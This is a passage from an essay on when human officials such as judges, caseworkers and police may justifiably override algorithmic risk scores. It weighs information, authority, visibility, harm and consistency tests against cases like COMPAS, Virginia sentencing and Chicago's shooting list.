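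These arguments support only officials who look at the individual. A judge who gives a shorter sentence to everyone under 23 is generalising too, and a clerk who accepts every score isn't judging anyone's case. Binns also warns that using human judgement unevenly can create its own inequities. For example, if an agency sends only borderline scores to a caseworker, everyone else gets no individual attention. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, notes that European law recognises a right to a human decision and American law is moving the same way, but no jurisdiction has defined the right precisely.

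A third argument draws on the political scientist Michael Lipsky's work on street-level bureaucrats, his term for officials who deal directly with the public. He argued that their decisions, routines and ways of coping with uncertainty and pressure effectively become public policy. If so, a designer who expects perfect compliance is holding officials to a standard that public services didn't meet before they had models.

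Lipsky's description of what officials do doesn't show that they ought to do it. He also observed that agencies consistently favour some clients over others despite official rules. According to his book's publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation, he warned that routines and simplifications can divert a policy from its intended direction and undermine citizens' expectation of even-handed treatment.

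### The case against

A caseworker who knows a family well may have a better estimate of *p*, the probability of harm. That knowledge doesn't make the caseworker an authority on how bad a needless investigation (*a*) or a missed case (*m*) is. The public should decide how many families the state should disturb to protect one child, and voters can't remove a caseworker who decides this badly, as they could a legislature.

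People with similar cases also have a claim to similar treatment, whichever official they get. Heller, in *Impersonal Rules vs Discretion and Kadi Justice*, quotes an account of the American sentencing guidelines, which lawmakers introduced to reduce the "unfettered discretion" of judges and parole authorities. Many judges replied that the guidelines were deeply unfair because they left too little room for the particulars of a case. The lawmakers were appealing to fairness too, because they worried about similar defendants receiving different sentences.

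Discretion can also be merely formal. Green (2021) argues that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm. For example, an adviser with ten minutes for each jobseeker and no practical way to check a score has formal authority over the result but little real authority, and will still have to answer for a bad decision. The agency has then transferred the blame without transferring control. Bernardo Zacka, describing his own book for Rorotoko, similarly says that front-line officials are the first to take the blame when things go wrong, although the public decided how many resources they would have.

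### Why the designer's intent is not automatically the standard

The designer's aims may be wrong even when the second decision maker knows nothing more than the designer. In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) ask who gets to choose the objective, and point out that common definitions of fairness take the designer's objective for granted. Under these definitions, if an employer can predict productivity perfectly and hires only to maximise profit, its decisions are fair, however unequal the results.

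Kasy and Abebe illustrate this with COMPAS scores. One common definition of fairness requires that people with high scores reoffend at the same rate in each racial group. They compared the actual scores with two imaginary sets. One set lowered every Black defendant's score by a point and raised every white defendant's by a point, and the other predicted reoffending perfectly.

| Scores | Reoffending among high scorers, Black and white | Gap in average jail time between the groups | Average jail time | Spread of jail time (middle half of defendants) |
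|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for race | 67% and 55% | 12.2 days | 44.2 days | 23.8 days |
| Actual | 64% and 60% | 23.5 days | 43.6 days | 25.0 days |
| Perfect prediction | 100% and 100% | 23.0 days | 56.7 days | 59.9 days |

The scores become fairer by this definition from each row to the next, while jail time becomes more unequal. The racial gap grows only between the first two rows, and perfect prediction mainly increases the differences among individuals. The jail times are estimates that depend on the assumption, which Kasy and Abebe call strong, that a defendant's score was as good as random after accounting for the facts in the data. Even so, the comparison shows how a tool could do exactly what its designer wanted and still give people good reason to object.

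Kasy and Abebe also propose a way to find out whose interests a yes-or-no policy favours, much as Björkegren and colleagues did for PROGRESA's ranking of households. Suppose a training course costs €1,000 per person. Someone who values gains equally would offer a place to anyone who would gain more than that. More generally, a policy that offers places only when they are worth the cost must satisfy

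*weight* × *gain* > *cost*

for each person who gets a place, and the reverse for each person who doesn't. If Anna gets a place and would earn €2,000 more because of it, her weight must be above 0.5. If Ben is turned away and would have earned €4,000 more, his weight must be below 0.25. The policy therefore values an extra euro for Anna at more than twice an extra euro for Ben.

Kasy and Abebe treat these weights as one measure of people's effective social power. This uses "power" loosely, because a weight describes how much someone's interests count, which can differ from how much say they have. A child-protection agency may give great weight to the interests of a two-year-old who has no say in any decision.

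In *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, Kasy (2026) argues that algorithms usually become controversial because people disagree about the objective, and that failure to achieve it is rarely the main problem. He proposes democratic control, in which the people affected by algorithmic decisions have a say over them. The economist David Autor (2026), reviewing Kasy's book, agrees that citizens don't need technical training to judge what an algorithm maximises, with what data and over what choices, but he expects the book's prescriptions to make many readers uncomfortable.

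Rambachan and colleagues distinguish a policymaker's social objective from the private objective of an algorithm's designer. A lender's model might recommend expensive loans because they bring in more fees. If a clerk offers customers a cheaper loan instead, the clerk departs from the lender's objective, but the customers are better off.

But Kasy's argument gives a say over the objective to the people affected, such as the borrower, the defendant or the jobseeker, who are usually neither the designer nor the second decision maker. It therefore doesn't make the clerk the right person to choose the objective either. A transfer of control between the designer and the second decision maker can leave the affected people with as little say as before. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that we have to judge an algorithm's harms in the organisation and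 political system that use it, because its statistical properties are a poor guide to what happens to people.

### Five tests

A second decision maker can justify departing from the designer's policy if they know something that would have changed the designer's decision, or if they have the right to settle the aim on which the two disagree. In either case, the departure should also be visible, worth any losses it causes, and applied consistently.

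A second decision maker passes the *information* test if they know facts that bear on the decision and use them well. Someone who passes serves the designer's aims better than the model could, so nobody has to decide whose aims should prevail. Confidence isn't enough to pass. If the facts concern risk, the overridden cases should turn out better than the score predicted. Most of the judges Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied would fail, because their overrides were no better than random.

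If the parties disagree about values, better information can't settle the matter. Under the *authority* test, the decision belongs to whoever has the right to make it, which depends on the aim. A judge may have authority over how much a defendant's youth reduces blame, but has none to treat race as a reason for punishment. A software company's right to choose what it sells doesn't include a right to decide how many needless detentions a county should accept. When a statute leaves an aim open, the legislature may have wanted officials to settle it, but an official has a much weaker claim to authority when ignoring an aim that the legislature has clearly settled.

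The *visibility* test requires that someone with the power to correct a departure can see that it happened and find out why. Otherwise, nobody can check whether the person who departed had better information, as they may claim. A legislature that doesn't know judges are ignoring its aims can't object, so its silence isn't consent. The test also applies to designers. A designer who secretly steers a judge with false numbers may restore the designer's values, but fails the test because the judge can't contest the steering.

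Whether a transfer of control is acceptable depends partly on who suffers if the person acting on the model's output is wrong. A man who refuses a biopsy at a 15% risk of cancer bears the consequences himself, so he should have the final say even if the model's designer would have chosen differently. When a clinic head double-books a slot, most of the harm falls on patients. People tend to underestimate harm to others, so a transfer of control needs a stronger justification when the harm falls on someone with no say in the decision.

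The *consistency* test compares the people who make the decisions. Suppose two judges each see 50 defendants with a 30% risk of missing court and 50 with a 45% risk. One judge detains anyone above 25%, so she detains all 100 of her defendants. The other detains only those above 50%, so he releases all 100 of his, and on average 37.5 of them miss court. If both judges used a cutoff of 40%, they would still detain 100 people in total, but on average only 30 of those released would miss court. Needless detentions would also fall, from 62.5 to 55. Inconsistent cutoffs therefore cause avoidable errors of both kinds, regardless of which kind one considers worse.

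### Virginia and Chicago

The evidence in both cases is incomplete. Differences in criminal records may partly explain the judges' leniency towards young defendants, and the claim that Chicago officers used the list to find suspects comes mainly from the police. The table is based on the assumption that judges did favour young defendants and that officers did search the list after shootings.

| Test | Leniency towards the young in Virginia | Searching the list for suspects in Chicago |
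|---|---|---|
| Information | Relevant to blame, unproven for risk | Local knowledge, but the list was a poor guide to suspects |
| Authority | Strong | Doubtful |
| Visibility | Partial | Poor |
| Cost | Possible future victims | People on the list, including likely victims |
| Consistency | Same tendency overall, but judges varied | Different practices across districts |

The judges have a good claim to authority. The legislature left them free to ignore the score, and courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. The sentencing commission added points for youth because young people reoffend more often, but that didn't settle whether they deserve harsher sentences.

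The judges did less well on visibility. Their sentences were on record, but they could ignore a recommendation for diversion without giving a reason, and Stevenson and Doleac had to infer the leniency from statistics. The legislature could have objected only after someone had worked out that the practice existed. The harm is also hard to assess, because nobody can identify the victims who might have been spared if a judge had been stricter.

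The tests should apply to each kind of departure rather than to discretion as a whole, because a court can defend its judges' freedom to be lenient with young defendants without defending everything else they do with that freedom. The same judges also gave Black defendants longer sentences than otherwise similar people with the same score. Unless facts missing from the records explain that difference, it fails the authority test.

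In Chicago, an officer investigating a shooting might know a great deal about the neighbourhood. The list added little to that knowledge, since its first version predicted who would be killed. Victims and perpetrators overlap, so being on the list had some relevance, but a person's risk of being killed is weak evidence that they shot someone.

The officers didn't clearly break any rule, because headquarters had given districts so much freedom in using the list. Police have the power to investigate shootings, but that doesn't settle whether they should treat a list of people in danger as a list of suspects. Residents might well have accepted visits from social workers but not searches by detectives. They had little chance to judge, because an officer can look up a name without recording why.

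The police do worst on the harm test, because the list could have protected some of the people who instead faced more suspicion. If a commander had used the same discretion to send a social worker to everyone on the list, the district would still have differed from its neighbours, but with much less risk of harm.

### When the tests conflict

Decisions based on good private information can look like unequal treatment. In the 1,000-person example, a caseworker who can recognise danger acts on 100 of the 300 people with a 30% score and leaves the other 200 alone. An auditor who sees only the scores will find that people with the same score were treated differently, and can't tell whether their cases were really alike. If the agency insists on acting on everyone with that score, its decisions will be uniform but will ignore what the caseworker knows.

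Recording the facts that justify a change to a jobseeker's score would help the auditor but could harm the jobseeker. A jobseeker might tell an adviser about an addiction in confidence, and the adviser could then justify changing the score only by breaking that confidence. The adviser might instead record that a health matter affected the decision and explain it privately to a supervisor, which gives the auditor less information to protect the jobseeker.

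The authority test can also favour a policy that burdens people with little influence. Poland's profiling system was more likely to put single mothers, disabled people and rural residents in the group that got the least help. A clerk who quietly moved them to a better profile would have protected only those the clerk happened to meet, and another clerk could have used the same freedom to make things worse for them. An open challenge is usually better. The Human Rights Commissioner's legal case led the government to withdraw the system for everyone.

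In Virginia, stricter adherence to the score would make judges more consistent but could end their leniency towards the young. It need not do so, because the simplest rule that Stevenson and Doleac simulated changed sentences only for defendants whom the score recommended for diversion. A legislature could therefore require judges to follow the score when it recommends diversion and let them remain lenient towards everyone else. The rule would still need an exception for a judge who learns that a low-scoring defendant is dangerous.

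### Safeguards and what they cost

| Safeguard | What it preserves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on overrides | Most of the designer's policy | Useful private information once the cap is reached |
| Written reasons | Discretion, with a record for review | Staff time and some justified overrides |
| Published objectives | The public's ability to challenge the aims | Open conflict over difficult trade-offs |
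| Monitoring of aggregate results | Freedom in individual cases | Collection of sensitive data |
| Comparing inferred with intended values | Freedom in individual cases, with a check on whose interests count | Expert work and a risk of mistaking information for bias |
| Contractual limits on use | The supplier's original purpose | Some beneficial new uses |

A *cap* on overrides is worth having only if the designer sufficiently doubts that the second decision maker has useful extra information. Suppose the second decision maker in the 1,000-person example may override at most 50 recommendations. If they know only the score, the cap reduces the designer's loss by 125, from 640 to 515. If they can divide the 30% group into people at 70% and 10%, the loss is 465 with the cap, which is 75 more than the 390 under unlimited discretion. The cap is better on average only if the designer thinks there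 is more than a 37.5% chance that the second decision maker has no such information.

Requiring *written reasons* avoids this fixed limit but makes each override more work. Suppose a caseworker who shares the designer's values knows that someone's risk is only 10%, while the software recommends action. On average, holding back would do as much good as preventing half a false alarm. If writing the explanation is more trouble to the caseworker than that benefit is worth, they will act needlessly. An agency could reduce this pressure by asking for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including those that follow the recommendation.

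There is little evidence on this safeguard. In Allegheny County, needing a supervisor's approval may have led hotline workers to investigate against their own judgement, but only 41 reports support that. Virginia didn't ask judges for reasons when they refused a recommended diversion, so its experience doesn't show what effect asking would have had. Green says that both written reasons and supervisors' approval still need evaluation.

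Published objectives can help officials who want to serve the designer but don't know how. Tschiatschek and colleagues argue that second decision makers need tailored explanations and a clear account of their role. The explanation should cover the policy's purpose as well as how the algorithm reached its answer. They cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an algorithm's recommendations, whether or not they were correct. Officials also may not follow a published aim. Virginia's legislature stated its goal, but judges diverted fewer than half of the people the score selected.

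Monitoring aggregate results can reveal problems that no single office would notice, such as the gap between men and women at the two job centres. But a single average can hide problems, as it would have hidden the opposite effects on poorer and richer defendants in Skeem, Scurich and Monahan's experiment. An agency would need separate results for different groups and levels of risk, and some groups will be too small for reliable estimates.

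*Comparing inferred with intended values* would let a designer see whose interests the realised policy favours. Kasy and Abebe set out a related audit, which estimates how a change in policy affects inequality. The auditor must first choose which outcomes matter, how to measure inequality, and whether to count the wider population or only the people the algorithm scores. These are value judgements, so the auditor shouldn't make them alone.

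The audit also assumes that the data contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. A caseworker's private information can therefore distort the audit's results, and it can distort those of the method used on PROGRESA in the same way. Mexico replaced PROGRESA's score for other reasons, so that case doesn't show whether officials would change a policy after seeing the weights it implied.

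Contractual limits are difficult to enforce because a supplier rarely sees what a customer does with an output. The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis cited his COMPAS scores despite a written warning in the sentencing report. Controls on access may work better. Chicago's scores appeared in arrest records, where officers could easily use them against people. If access had been limited to outreach staff, a detective would have had to ask for the scores and give a reason.

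Limits on use can also prevent good uses. If a contract allowed a clinic to use a no-show score only for double-booking, the clinic couldn't use it to offer patients free rides. When the customer is a public body, a strict contract may let a private company decide what the public can do with a tool bought with public money.

Green would have much of this scrutiny happen before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that its staff can provide the oversight it promises. The plan would then need democratic review and approval by the public. This would settle who has authority over the aims before anyone acts on a score, but it would take time and could delay useful tools. In Chicago, public approval of a list for outreach wouldn't have been enough if officers had later used the list to find suspects. The approval would have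 to cover a particular use, so that any new use needed a new decision.
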